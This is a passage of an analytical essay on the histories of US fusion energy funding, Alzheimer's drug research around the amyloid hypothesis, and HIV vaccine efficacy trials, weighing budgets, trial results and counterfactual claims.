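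The programme also abandoned some approaches. Officials ended work on the theta pinch, which squeezes plasma with a rapidly rising magnetic field, after discouraging experiments in the 1970s. The largest mirror machine, MFTF-B, cost close to $400 million, and the government cancelled it as soon as engineers had finished and commissioned it. Smaller mirror machines had performed below expectations, and the budget could not cover the running costs of both MFTF-B and TFTR. As funding fell further, managers protected the tokamak by cutting almost everything else.

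In 1990 an advisory committee recommended doubling the US fusion budget, from $318 million to $620 million by fiscal year 1996. Congress appropriated $244 million for that year. Republicans had won both houses in November 1994 and were looking for savings, while fusion's managers were asking to join ITER, which would cost all the partners about $10 billion in total, and to build another tokamak at home for about $1 billion. Energy was cheap, and critics could say that the programme had settled on the tokamak too early. Rowberg calls this a 40 percent budget cut, although the appropriations in his table fell by about a third. Princeton shut TFTR down in 1997, the new tokamak was never built, and the United States left ITER in 1998.

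Congress also told the Department of Energy to refocus the programme on plasma science. Fusion moved from the department's energy budget to its science budget, under the name Fusion Energy Sciences, with no target date for a power plant. In 1999 a White House budget examiner told a meeting of fusion supporters that his office would judge the programme by scientific excellence, as it judged high-energy physics. Funding settled at around $230 million a year and rose to $250 million in fiscal year 2000.

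The new description probably saved the programme from further cuts, but it limited what researchers could ask for. Engineering work shrank to what Dean calls "a skeleton of what it once was". He adds that most fusion scientists, and most students entering the field, still wanted to produce energy. Those who wanted larger machines learned to argue for the "science of burning plasma physics", meaning the study of plasmas that fusion reactions keep hot. Rowberg thought this arrangement was unstable, because the science would eventually need machines too expensive for a science budget.

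The United States rejoined ITER in January 2003, and in 2006 seven partners signed an agreement to build it in France. They expected a first plasma in 2016. After repeated delays, the project's managers adopted a schedule in 2024 that had research starting in 2034 and deuterium-tritium experiments in 2039. Assembly has since gone better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that engineers had installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months early. They installed the seventh on 25 and 26 November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

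### Did outside events set the budget?

Conn, a fusion engineer who chaired the government's fusion advisory committee during the restructuring, concluded that an outside event had caused every large rise or fall in American fusion funding after 1970. Scientific progress, he thought, brought small increases and at most kept the budget from falling below a certain level when other programmes were losing money. He advised the field to keep its work balanced between science and engineering and to have a credible project ready for the next unexpected event.

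His best example is laser fusion, which the US government pays for mainly as part of its nuclear weapons programme. Researchers had been asking for a much larger laser since the mid-1980s, and officials kept refusing. Many weapons designers opposed it because they preferred to spend the money on underground tests. In 1992 President Bush signed a law that halted those tests. The designers then needed another way to check that old warheads still worked, so they began to support the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. By 1999 the budget for this kind of fusion had passed $500 million a year, more than two and a half times its earlier level.

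Events in the mid-1990s also support Conn. Congress cut the fusion budget by a third just after TFTR had produced more than 10 million watts of fusion power, one of the field's best results until then.

Other parts of the record fit the thesis less well. The American magnetic fusion budget fell 30 percent after inflation between fiscal years 1985 and 1988, according to Rowberg's figures, although Conn thought the 1985 Geneva summit had protected it later in the decade. At the summit, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to cooperate on fusion, which did lead to ITER. The second oil shock, in 1979, led to the 1980 Act but not to a real increase in funding. The boom of the 1970s had begun before the embargo. So an outside event can create an opportunity that a government may not fund. The thesis is also hard to refute, because thirty years contain enough wars, recessions and elections for a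 historian to find one shortly before almost any budget change.

Two later developments are a better test, because Conn could not have chosen them. On 5 December 2022, researchers at NIF fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back, a gain of about 1.5. This was the first controlled ignition, about twelve years after the date Dean had given for the attempt. NIF is the one machine with net fusion energy that Shankland referred to in August 2026, though its lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for the 2022 shot.

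Even the ignition result was followed by only modest growth in federal funding, of the kind Conn described. Congress gave the Fusion Energy Sciences programme $763 million for 2023 and $790 million for 2024, up from $713 million in 2022. New private investment fell. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade group, counted $2.8 billion in the year to mid-2022, before the ignition, $1.4 billion in the next year and $0.9 billion in the year after that.

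The private boom as a whole is harder to fit into Conn's account. Tracey (2026), in *Nuclear fusion industry attracts record annual funding of $4.48bn*, puts private investment since 2021 at $14.24 billion. Marshall (2026), in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*, describes the same total as a 650 percent increase since 2021, which implies that nearly $2 billion of it had already been invested by then. The association surveyed 56 companies, more than twice as many as in 2021, and counted over 16,000 people in the industry's workforce.

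Part of the explanation lies outside fusion, in technology companies' demand for electricity for AI data centres. *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026) describes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, promoting fusion as the answer at a ground-breaking ceremony for a company he has invested in. But a technical advance came first. In September 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested a large magnet made from a new superconducting tape. It reached a field of 20 tesla, strong enough for a much smaller tokamak. Later that year CFS raised $1.8 billion, still the largest single investment in any fusion company.

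Conn's thesis explains public budgets much better than private ones. Conn was writing about a government programme, where fusion has to compete with everything else voters want. A private investor needs only to believe that one company has a chance at a very large market. The events of 2021 suggest that such investors will pay for a technical milestone if it makes the next machine cheaper.

### What kept people in the field

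Historians have recorded fusion's funding much more carefully than its staffing, so it is easier to say which institutions employed researchers through the lean years than how many researchers gave up. National laboratories employed many of them. In 1976 most of the American work took place at five large sites, including Princeton, Livermore and Oak Ridge. A big machine gave a laboratory years of steady work. TFTR started up in late 1982, about nine years after the oil shock that made it possible, and ran until 1997. Conn thought these long construction and operating periods did a lot to stabilise the programme.

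Universities gave researchers another reason to stay. Their work on fusion had created plasma physics, an academic subject with its own journals, doctoral students and uses outside energy. As early as 1964, the congressional committee on atomic energy wrote that this new knowledge justified the investment. Plasma physicists could therefore publish and become professors without bringing a power station any closer. This solved much of the problem of building a career around a goal forty years away.

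Fusion research also had sponsors whose motives had little to do with cheap electricity, and a field whose sponsors have different motives is less likely to lose them all at once. Laser fusion researchers drew on the weapons budget, which grew as the energy budget shrank. International projects gave governments a diplomatic reason to continue. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States cancelled many exchanges with it but kept the fusion ones. In 2001, leaders of the House Science Committee pressed for another look at ITER because they feared that the United States would fall behind.

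The path from MIT's last big tokamak to Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) shows how researchers can carry on after their machine shuts down. Alcator C-Mod was a compact tokamak with unusually strong magnets, and in 2000 it was one of only two medium-sized tokamaks that the American programme still supported. The Department of Energy later decided to stop funding it, while the American share of ITER took up more of the budget. On its last day, 30 September 2016, the researchers tried three ways of reaching high plasma pressure, and one set a record that still stands. Graziano (2026) explains in *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*, a post on the CFS blog, that this mattered because fusion power rises with the square of the pressure, so doubling the pressure lets engineers build a machine with a quarter of the volume.

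Bob Mumgaard and Brandon Sorbom, who had both worked on C-Mod, founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems with several colleagues in 2018 to build a commercial successor to the machine. Phil Snyder, who helped design and run some of C-Mod's final experiments, joined later. By August 2026 the company had raised $4 billion, by its own estimate about 30 percent of all the capital in the fusion industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

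Its demonstration machine, SPARC, should produce 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power with a gain of more than 10. That month, Trabish (2026) reported in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* that SPARC was about 80 percent complete, according to Mumgaard, now the chief executive. CFS plans to follow SPARC in the early 2030s with ARC, a 400-megawatt power station in Virginia. Experts disagree about when fusion will be commercial, and as of late 2026 no fusion experiment had produced more electricity than its facility consumed.

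CFS could start quickly because public money had funded its founders' training and tests of the physics for more than two decades. But this account comes from the company and follows the team that stayed together to found it. It omits the C-Mod researchers who left fusion in 2016 and the people from the mirror and theta pinch programmes, whose machines had no comparable successor.

### Was fusion ever properly funded?

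Supporters often answer the joke that fusion is always thirty years away by pointing to the 1976 plan. They say Congress funded 29 percent of the aggressive programme, so the lack of a reactor is no surprise. The United States spent $15.8 billion, in 2000 dollars, on magnetic fusion in the half-century up to 2000, while level III of the plan alone would have taken about $38 billion over 21 years. Dean wrote in 2004 that magnetic fusion would probably have reached ignition already if the government had built the small ignition tokamak that the 1990 committee recommended. Rowberg, who was not an advocate, conceded that with the money a demonstration plant could possibly have been running by the dates in the plan.

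These arguments explain why there was no demonstration reactor in 1998, but they do not show that one would have worked. The best evidence comes from the machines governments did pay for, and it is not encouraging. TFTR, which Congress expected to give the first major demonstration of breakeven, cost three times its original ceiling. Conn and Dean both say the large tokamaks of the 1990s roughly reached breakeven, but the best Q that Rowberg reports for an actual deuterium-tritium plasma is 0.6. MFTF-B received its full construction budget but never ran an experiment. NIF and ITER have each received billions of dollars and fell many years behind schedule.

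Even if the physics had gone well, most of the work would have remained. In 1976, planners listed 21 major elements that a demonstration reactor would need. Only four were physics, and the rest included magnets, materials, tritium handling and maintenance. Rowberg expected the engineering to be as difficult as the science. More money in the 1980s would have helped with the engineering, but nobody can say how much. Dean also had a stake in his counterfactual, since he drew up the plan and later ran an organisation that promotes fusion.

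Governments never built the large reactors planned in 1976, so seventy years without a fusion power station are weaker evidence against fusion than they would be if those reactors had been built and had failed. They are much better evidence that governments will not pay for a distant energy source at the rate its planners ask, except during an energy crisis. A researcher deciding whether to join the field in 1980 would have needed to estimate both the odds that fusion could work and the odds that Congress would keep paying, and the 1976 plan included neither estimate.

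## The history of Alzheimer's drug research

Unlike fusion researchers, who could measure how close a plasma came to the conditions a reactor needs, Alzheimer's researchers have never had an interim measure that everyone trusts. The measure they have used most is the amount of amyloid in a patient's brain, and they have argued for more than thirty years about whether lowering it helps the patient.

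### The amyloid hypothesis

In Alzheimer's disease, plaques of amyloid-beta form between neurons, and tangles of tau form inside them. In the 1980s biochemists identified amyloid-beta and found that cells make it by cutting up a larger protein, the amyloid precursor protein. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed that the build-up of amyloid-beta causes the tangles, the death of neurons and finally the dementia. If they were right, a drug that prevented the build-up, or cleared it early enough, should stop the disease.

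Much of the amyloid hypothesis's appeal came from families whose members develop Alzheimer's in middle age. The mutations responsible are in the gene for APP, the protein from which amyloid-beta is cut, and in two genes that code for part of the enzyme that cuts it. People with Down's syndrome carry an extra copy of the APP gene, and nearly all of them have amyloid plaques by age 40. In 2012 researchers in Iceland found a rare variant of APP that reduces amyloid production and seems to protect its carriers from dementia.

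The evidence was weaker for the ordinary form of the disease, which develops in old age and makes up 95 to 99 percent of cases according to *Alzheimer’s Disease, and Breast and Prostate Cancer Research*. The best-known genetic risk for this form is a variant called APOE4, and people with two copies are nearly 15 times as likely to develop the disease. APOE affects how the brain clears amyloid, but it has other functions too. In 1991 a pathologist reported plaques in the brains of old people who had died without signs of dementia. The mice that convinced many drug companies carried a human gene from the rare inherited form. Their brains filled with plaques and their memories failed, but the mice partly recovered when researchers removed the amyloid. By 2019 companies had tried removing amyloid in patients many times without a clear success.

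### What the 99.6 percent figure counts

Cummings, Morstorf and Zhong (2014), in *Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline*, searched the US registry of clinical trials for 2002 to 2012 and found 413 Alzheimer's trials of 244 compounds. Regulators approved only one of these compounds, memantine, which eases symptoms without slowing the disease. Cummings and colleagues excluded 14 compounds still in phase 3, the large trials that test whether a drug works, and calculated a failure rate of 99.6 percent for the other 230.

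The calculation behind the 99.6 percent failure rate excluded unfinished drugs only if they were in phase 3, so it counted those still in phase 1 or 2 as failures. About 70 therapies were in those earlier phases in February 2014. Companies also drop drugs because of side effects or badly run trials, so the figure isn't the share of drugs shown not to work, although people often quote it that way. It also isn't a failure rate for the amyloid approach, because more than a third of the 413 trials tested drugs meant to improve thinking temporarily.

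*Alzheimer's disease drug-development pipeline* counted 221 trials of drugs meant to change the course of the disease. None had beaten a placebo on its main measure, although a few were still running. The paper reports that 145 of these trials, about two thirds, were aimed at amyloid. That figure may be a mistake, because 145 is also its total for trials of small-molecule drugs with any target. Its count of compounds is probably more reliable, with 70 of 146 aimed at amyloid and only 13 at tau.

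Researchers had to wait a long time to learn that a drug had failed. Phase 3 trials of antibodies and vaccines lasted 139 weeks on average, compared with 35 weeks for drugs that sharpen thinking. Phase 2 trials had an average of 142 participants and phase 3 trials 833, so companies often committed to a large trial on limited evidence. In most years, a researcher who wanted to revise the odds after every failure would have had little new evidence to use.

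### How one approach came to dominate

In 2019, more than two dozen scientists told a journalist how hard it had been to pursue ideas outside the amyloid hypothesis. Rachael Neve, who had helped find the APP gene in 1987, wanted to study how neurons die. She said a programme officer at an NIH institute advised her to at least collaborate with amyloid researchers, or the institute would give her no more grants. About ten years after the discovery, she left Alzheimer's research and made a career in gene editing.

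Ruth Itzhaki of the University of Manchester found herpes virus in the brains of Alzheimer's patients in 1991 and came to suspect that infection causes the disease. Nearly half a dozen journals rejected her first paper on it. In 2004 she applied for a fellowship that the Alzheimer's Association advertised for unconventional work. One of the four reviewers gave her application top marks, but another called her subject "a fringe topic", and a third rated the application poor. When money is this scarce, one or two hostile reviews can get a proposal rejected. The journal rejections also counted against her in 2010, when a reviewer complained that few of her papers had appeared in the most respected journals.

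Younger scientists had more to lose. When Malú Tansey, who studied inflammation in the brain, gave her first university talk as a junior professor in 2002, a senior colleague stood up and said that inflammation had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. She shifted most of her work to Parkinson's disease. In New York, a trainee of Nikolaos Robakis saw Robakis's proposals fail and switched to a safer subject.

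Companies took advice from the same senior academics. One industry scientist said that executives could blame the experts if an amyloid drug failed, but would have no such excuse if they had backed something else. Raymond Tesi, who was trying to start a company to treat brain inflammation, said he could barely get a meeting with investors. He estimated that about 90 percent of all Alzheimer's spending in 2015 was based on the assumption that amyloid was the right target. Tesi had a rival treatment to promote, and the share of public spending was probably lower. In 2022 about half of NIH's Alzheimer's money went to projects that mentioned amyloid, though the field had begun to diversify by then.

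The chemists in Kitcher's model choose the favoured method because it offers each of them the best odds. These scientists say that researchers were also penalized for working on anything else. Their testimony has an obvious weakness, since most grant proposals fail and rejected applicants tend to blame the reviewers. Nobody has compared how amyloid and non-amyloid proposals of equal quality fared. But some of the support for their account came from people with no such grievance. Zaven Khachaturian, who had overseen NIH's early Alzheimer's funding, said that amyloid's partisans came to fill the review panels. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, one of the best-known amyloid researchers, denied any deliberate attempt to block other approaches and blamed low budgets, but he had "no doubt" that broader research would have brought more progress. Paul Aisen of the University of Southern California, another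 leading supporter, rejected even that claim. Economists have since looked for gatekeeping more systematically, by studying what happens to a subject after its star scientists die.

Daniel Alkon, a former NIH laboratory head, thought the field would have been 10 or 15 years further ahead if it had not concentrated on amyloid. He was developing a drug called bryostatin to restore the connections between neurons, but it failed in a placebo-controlled trial later in 2019. Tesi's anti-inflammatory drug missed its main goal in 2025, and so did an antiviral drug that Columbia University tested based on an idea close to Itzhaki's. These results make Alkon's estimate hard to believe, but they don't show that the alternatives are wrong, just as the first three failures of amyloid drugs didn't show that the amyloid hypothesis was wrong.

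### Why supporters kept going

Supporters of the amyloid hypothesis point out that none of the failed trials undermines the genetic evidence. Mutations that affect amyloid production cause the disease, and a variant that lowers production protects against it. These findings are hard to explain if plaques are a by-product of some other process that kills neurons, as critics often hold.

Defenders of the amyloid hypothesis also argue that trials of anti-amyloid drugs started too late. Brain scans show amyloid accumulating 15 or 20 years before the first symptoms. By the time a patient has dementia, many neurons are dead, and removing the plaques won't bring them back. Similarly, statins help prevent heart attacks but can't regrow heart muscle. Some participants may not have had the disease. Early trials recruited people based on their symptoms, and in one trial of an antibody called bapineuzumab,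 scans showed little amyloid in over a third of participants without the APOE4 gene variant.

Two of the drugs removed little amyloid plaque. Bapineuzumab caused brain swelling at higher doses, so its developers used doses that barely changed the plaques. Eli Lilly's solanezumab bound to dissolved amyloid-beta and left the plaques almost unchanged. Trials of these drugs therefore couldn't show whether clearing amyloid would help.

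This defence does not fit the failure of BACE inhibitors, drugs that several companies developed to block an enzyme needed to make amyloid-beta. The drugs cut amyloid-beta production sharply, but patients on some of them did slightly worse than patients on placebo. Supporters reply that the enzyme has other functions in the brain. That may be true, but if so, it was also true before the trials began. Jack de la Torre of the University of Texas, who thinks poor blood flow causes the disease, said that academics had met each failure with "some lame excuse".

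But the supporters' explanations led to a different kind of trial. From about 2015, companies recruited people with mild symptoms, used scans to confirm that they had amyloid and gave them antibodies that could clear most of it. Researchers are still testing the argument for treating people even earlier. Solanezumab failed in a trial of people without symptoms in 2023, though once again it hadn't cleared the plaques. Eli Lilly's registry entry for *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)* lists 2,996 participants without symptoms and a completion date of November 2027. Donanemab does clear plaques, so supporters would find a failure in that trial much harder to explain away.

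### Money grew while the trials failed

NIH spent $425 million on Alzheimer's research in 2012 and $2.4 billion in 2019. By fiscal year 2026, annual federal funding had reached about $3.9 billion. Part of the increase comes from including related dementias in the later totals, but fusion research had no comparable increase in funding. Over the same period, bapineuzumab failed, solanezumab failed three times, and several BACE inhibitors failed.

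The increase owed a lot to patients' families and the Alzheimer's Association, which organised them to lobby both parties. In January 2011 President Obama signed the National Alzheimer's Project Act, which Congress had passed without opposition. The act required a national plan, and the first edition set the goal of preventing and effectively treating the disease by 2025. In 2014 Congress told NIH to send it a yearly budget request stating what the plan's goal would cost, without the usual editing by the White House. Only cancer and HIV research already had this arrangement. In its first request, for fiscal 2017, NIH asked for an extra $323 million, and Congress added $400 million. Fusion's planners, by contrast, had received less than a third of what they asked for.

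Advocates could use the failures to argue for more money. After reporting the 99.6 percent failure rate, Cummings and colleagues called for more support, noting that Alzheimer's cost the US economy more than cancer or heart disease but had only 108 trials in progress, compared with 1,438 for cancer. The argument worked because the need kept growing whether or not the research succeeded. An estimated 44 million people had dementia due to Alzheimer's, and Cummings and colleagues expected more than 100 million by 2050. Conn explained fusion's budgets by sudden outside events such as oil crises, whereas an ageing population puts pressure on Congress every year. When 2025 came without a cure, the funding continued. Congress had already extended the programme to 2035, and in October 2026 the government updated the national plan to prioritise prevention and early detection.

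The new money attracted investigators from other fields. It contributed little to the three antibodies that followed, because companies had begun developing them before the large increases started.

Companies behaved differently from Congress. Pfizer stopped looking for new Alzheimer's drugs in January 2018 and cut about 300 neuroscience jobs. Its managers could move the money to subjects with better odds, such as cancer, where Cummings and colleagues put the success rate at 19 percent. Other companies gave up one approach but stayed in the field. The review *Advances in the treatment of Alzheimer's disease* lists Eli Lilly, Merck and Johnson & Johnson among the companies that abandoned BACE inhibitors. Lilly kept working on antibodies and eventually had one that worked, at least by the standard of its own trial.

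### The antibodies of 2021 to 2024

The main trials of the three antibodies measured decline on the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB), an 18-point scale on which higher scores mean worse thinking and daily functioning. Each trial compared the drug with a placebo for about 18 months.

| Drug | Participants | Advantage over placebo on CDR-SB | Brain swelling on scans, drug / placebo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
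| Aducanumab, high dose, first trial | 1,638 | 0.39 points (22% less decline) | 35% / 3%, both trials together |
| Aducanumab, high dose, second trial | 1,647 | None | |
| Lecanemab | 1,795 | 0.45 points (27% less decline) | 13% / 2% |
| Donanemab | 1,736 | 0.70 points (29% less decline) | 24% / 2% |

Most of the swelling caused no symptoms, but it was serious in a few patients. Three people in the donanemab trial died after swelling or bleeding in the brain.

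Biogen stopped both trials of its drug aducanumab in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. That October, with more data, it announced that one of them had succeeded. Ten of the 11 outside advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted that this was not good enough evidence, and none voted that it was. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, accepting the field's intermediate measure, amyloid removal, in place of proven benefit because it was reasonably likely to help patients. Three advisers resigned, Medicare refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen gave it up in 2024.

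Lecanemab and donanemab had better evidence. Each met its main goal in a large trial, and the FDA fully approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. Some supporters saw this as the reward for thirty years of persistence. Since then, the dispute has mostly been about the size of the benefit. Doctors generally consider a one-point difference on the CDR-SB highly meaningful, according to pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026), and neither drug reached that threshold.

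In April 2026 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, pooled 17 trials of amyloid antibodies with 20,342 participants. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Amyloid-targeting Alzheimer's drugs 'probably' not effective* (2026) reports that the reviewers judged any effect on thinking or the severity of dementia at 18 months "trivial". Many dementia researchers and the British charity Alzheimer's Society (2026) objected. Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) notes that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn. The critics' best objection is that an average dominated by such drugs is weak evidence about the two still on the market. Even taken alone, though, those two showed advantages of only 0.45 and 0.70 points.

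Supporters expect the benefit to grow with time. PharmTech's *Lilly's Kisunla Demonstrates Growing Benefit in Treating Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) reports that people who started donanemab immediately had a 27 percent lower risk of progressing over three years than people who started later. Those groups were originally assigned at random, but Lilly had to compare its patients with people from a separate study to support its claim that the drug's benefit keeps growing. *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer's Disease* describes all these analyses as exploratory. The makers of lecanemab reported in November 2026 that five years of treatment cut the risk of reaching the next stage by 36 percent, also compared with people outside the trial.

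Another argument is that patients whose amyloid fell furthest declined most slowly. epocrates' *Lower amyloid levels after donanemab tied to slower Alzheimer’s progression* (2025) summarises an analysis that sorted 1,582 participants in the donanemab trial into ten groups by their lowest amyloid level. A group's average amyloid level predicted its average decline very closely. But the donanemab half of the trial had fewer than 1,582 people, so the groups with the most amyloid must consist largely of people on placebo. Some of the close fit therefore reflects only the difference between drug and placebo, which the trial had already shown.

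The successful trials make it hard to argue that amyloid is irrelevant, and a funder who had closed the whole approach after the failures of 2012 would have been wrong about amyloid. The trials don't settle whether so much of the field should have been working on it, because a drug that delays decline by a few months fits both Aisen's and Selkoe's views of the past.

### The retracted paper of 2006

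Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported in Nature in 2006 that they had isolated a type of small amyloid-beta clump, which they named Aβ*56, from the brains of mice. When they injected it into healthy young rats, the rats' memories got worse. They seemed to have found a substance that caused memory loss, and other researchers cited the paper more than 2,000 times. In July 2022 the journal Science published an investigation, based largely on the work of the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag, that found signs of doctored images. Nature retracted the paper in June 2024 with the agreement of every author except Lesné.

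The amyloid hypothesis was already 14 years old when the paper appeared, and the genetic evidence, the mice and the first amyloid vaccine all came earlier. None of the three antibodies was designed to attack Aβ*56. Lecanemab, for example, grew out of research on a Swedish family with an APP mutation. Some news reports nonetheless suggested that the fraud had misdirected the entire field, and IFLScience's *Alzheimer's Drugs That Target Amyloid Plaques Have No Meaningful Effects* counts the retraction among the incidents that have strengthened doubts about these drugs.

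The paper did matter for a narrower idea, that small soluble clumps of amyloid-beta, called oligomers, do more harm than plaques. It encouraged researchers to study oligomers when the plaque-clearing drugs were failing, and laboratories spent years looking for Aβ*56, often without success. But other groups had already reported harmful oligomers before 2006, using different methods.

### The trials of 2026

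A 2026 trial tested the oligomer idea directly. Acumen Pharmaceuticals designed an antibody, sabirnetug, to target oligomers in particular, and gave it or a placebo to 542 people with early Alzheimer's. *Sabirnetug Misses Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Alzheimer Disease Trial* (Walters, 2026) reports that both doses significantly lowered the amount of plaque, but neither slowed decline at 18 months. The company announced the result on 30 October and stopped developing the drug. A statistically significant reduction in plaque can still be small, so supporters of the amyloid hypothesis can argue again that the drug removed too little. Even so, sabirnetug is another drug that improved an interim measure without slowing patients' decline.

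Other approaches also had mixed results. AR1001, a daily pill meant partly to increase blood flow to the brain, missed its main goal in a phase 3 trial of 1,535 people. It looked better among patients who took no other Alzheimer's medicine, but that subgroup result will need testing in another trial.

The most encouraging news concerned diranersen, a drug that targets the protein tau. It is a short strand of genetic material, infused into the spinal fluid, that stops cells from making tau. Biogen licensed it in December 2019, nine months after halting the aducanumab trials, which gave the company most closely identified with amyloid an alternative to it. In CELIA, the drug's phase 2 trial, 416 people with early Alzheimer's received a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 76 weeks.

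Biogen's *Topline Results from Phase 2 CELIA Study of Diranersen (BIIB080)* (2026) acknowledges that the trial missed its primary endpoint, a dose response in which higher doses would slow decline more. The lowest dose did best. Fierce Biotech's *AAIC* reports that the 60 people who received it declined 26 percent less than the placebo group on the CDR-SB and 42 percent less on a test of thinking, but did no better on a measure of daily functioning. Biogen had chosen the endpoint because an earlier, smaller trial found stronger effects at higher doses. BioWorld's *Diranersen shines on clinical data in Celia trial* (2026) calls the reversal unexplained.

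Picking the best of several doses after seeing the results makes a lucky result more likely. If none of the three worked, and each had a 5 percent chance of looking effective by luck, the chance that at least one would do so could be as high as 14 percent. But the benefit could also be real. All three schedules reduced tau in the spinal fluid, by 50 to 65 percent according to Alzheimer Europe's *Biogen presents Phase II CELIA data for tau-targeting diranersen at AAIC* (2026), and the higher doses also helped on some measures. Meglio (2026) suggests there may be an optimal dose, beyond which the benefit shrinks.

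In November Biogen announced the two-year results for diranersen. At week 96 the low-dose group had declined 38 percent less on the CDR-SB than people first assigned to placebo. The difference was 1.09 points, larger than either approved antibody achieved in its main trial. But the placebo period had ended at week 76, and everyone who continued knew they would get the drug. A neurologist quoted in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) says that by week 96 the people first assigned to placebo had received either one dose or none. If a single dose helped them, the true benefit could be larger than 1.09 points. Dropouts or patients' expectations could have raised or lowered the figure.

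Biogen plans to start a phase 3 trial in 2027. As of July it had not chosen a dose, but its head of Alzheimer's clinical development told Fierce Biotech that the 60-milligram dose "definitely distinguishes itself".

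## The history of HIV vaccine research

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US Secretary of Health, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS. She said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Her forecast was nearly right, though people often quote it as a bad one. Esparza (2013), in *What Has 30 Years of HIV Vaccine Research Taught Us?*, dates the first human trial to 1986, in Zaire, and the first American one to 1988. The mistake, which many scientists shared, was to expect that testing would soon produce a vaccine that worked. In 1997 President Clinton challenged researchers to develop one within ten years, but the leading candidate failed a few months after that deadline.

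### Why HIV resists vaccines

Vaccine designers have no natural recovery from HIV to imitate. The virus copies its genes into the DNA of long-lived cells soon after it enters the body, so a vaccine has to stop it almost at once.

HIV also mutates very fast, and an antibody that blocks one strain often does nothing to the next. Antibodies can attack the virus only at the spikes on its surface, which it uses to enter cells. A coat of sugar molecules hides the parts of the spike that cannot change without disabling the virus. As aidsmap explains in *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026), the most exposed parts, which vary freely from strain to strain, act as decoys that draw the immune response.

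About a fifth of people with HIV eventually make antibodies that block many strains, typically after two years of infection. These broadly neutralising antibodies come too late to cure the people who make them, but they show that the human immune system can produce the kind of antibody a vaccine would need to elicit. Much of the field now hopes to train the immune system to make them before infection.

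### The efficacy trials

In an efficacy trial, thousands of people at risk of HIV receive either a vaccine or a placebo, and researchers count the infections in each group. About 43,000 people took part in the trials below.

| Trial | Result | Participants | Effect on infections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDSVAX, mainly North America | 2003 | about 5,400 | None |
| AIDSVAX, Thailand | 2003 | about 2,500 | None |
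| STEP, the Americas and Australia | 2007 | 3,000 | None overall; more infections in some vaccinated groups |
| RV144, Thailand | 2009 | 16,402 | 31 percent fewer |
| HVTN 505, United States | 2013 | about 2,500 | None |
| HVTN 702 (Uhambo), South Africa | 2020 | about 5,400 | None |
| Imbokodo, southern Africa | 2021 | about 2,600 | No significant effect |
| Mosaico, the Americas and Europe | 2023 | about 3,900 | None |
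| PrEPVacc, eastern and southern Africa | 2023–24 | about 1,500 | None |

The first designs followed the hepatitis B vaccine licensed in 1986, which uses a single protein from the virus's surface. AIDSVAX contained gp120, the outer part of the HIV spike. People who received it made antibodies, but these did not block the strains in circulation. After it failed, researchers turned to T cells, which kill infected cells. They hoped a T-cell vaccine would keep virus levels low in people who became infected, so that they stayed well longer and passed HIV on less often, but did not expect it to prevent infection. Esparza, who had worked on HIV vaccines since 1986, thought the field had been led by preconceived ideas in both periods, and one lesson he drew was to avoid "just following the fashion".

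The Thai trial, RV144, tested an unfashionable combination of a modified canarypox virus and the AIDSVAX protein, which had already failed by itself. Soon after the trial began, a group of prominent scientists objected in a letter to *Science*. They feared that it would fail and that another large, costly failure would damage the field, according to aidsmap's *Leading AIDS experts criticise major US vaccine trial*. In 2009 RV144 became the first HIV vaccine trial to show a statistically significant benefit, and as of September 2026 it was still the only one.

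That result is weaker than it sounds. It rested on 51 infections among vaccinated people and 74 in the placebo group, and two other analyses of the same data were not statistically significant. If all nine vaccines in the table were useless, and each trial had a 2.5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck, there would be about a 20 percent chance that at least one would show a benefit. HVTN 702 tested a similar vaccine in South Africa, and slightly more people became infected with the vaccine than with the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

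Supporters attribute the failure to the vaccines' different adjuvants, the ingredients that provoke a stronger immune reaction. The South African adjuvant produced a powerful but less specific response. Genoveffa Franchini of the US National Cancer Institute is now testing a version in monkeys that goes back to the Thai adjuvant and leaves out one of the decoys. This explanation may be right, but researchers had also adapted the South African vaccine to local strains, and the volunteers were at much higher risk than those in Thailand. Any of these differences could explain the failure, or RV144's result may have been due to chance.

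### The reorientation of 2008

The STEP trial tested a Merck vaccine that used a weakened cold virus, adenovirus 5, to carry three HIV genes into the body. The trial stopped in September 2007, as did Phambili, its companion trial in South Africa, which had enrolled 801 people. The vaccine neither prevented HIV infection nor lowered the amount of virus in people who became infected. Uncircumcised men who already had antibodies to adenovirus 5 seemed more likely to become infected if they had received the vaccine. Fauci, Johnston and colleagues (2008), in *HIV Vaccine Research*, called that finding tentative because the numbers were small and researchers had picked out the groups after seeing the results.

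The trial also discredited one of the field's main interim measures, which was how well a vaccine worked in monkeys infected with an artificial hybrid of the human and monkey viruses. Merck's vaccine had protected those monkeys but did not protect people.

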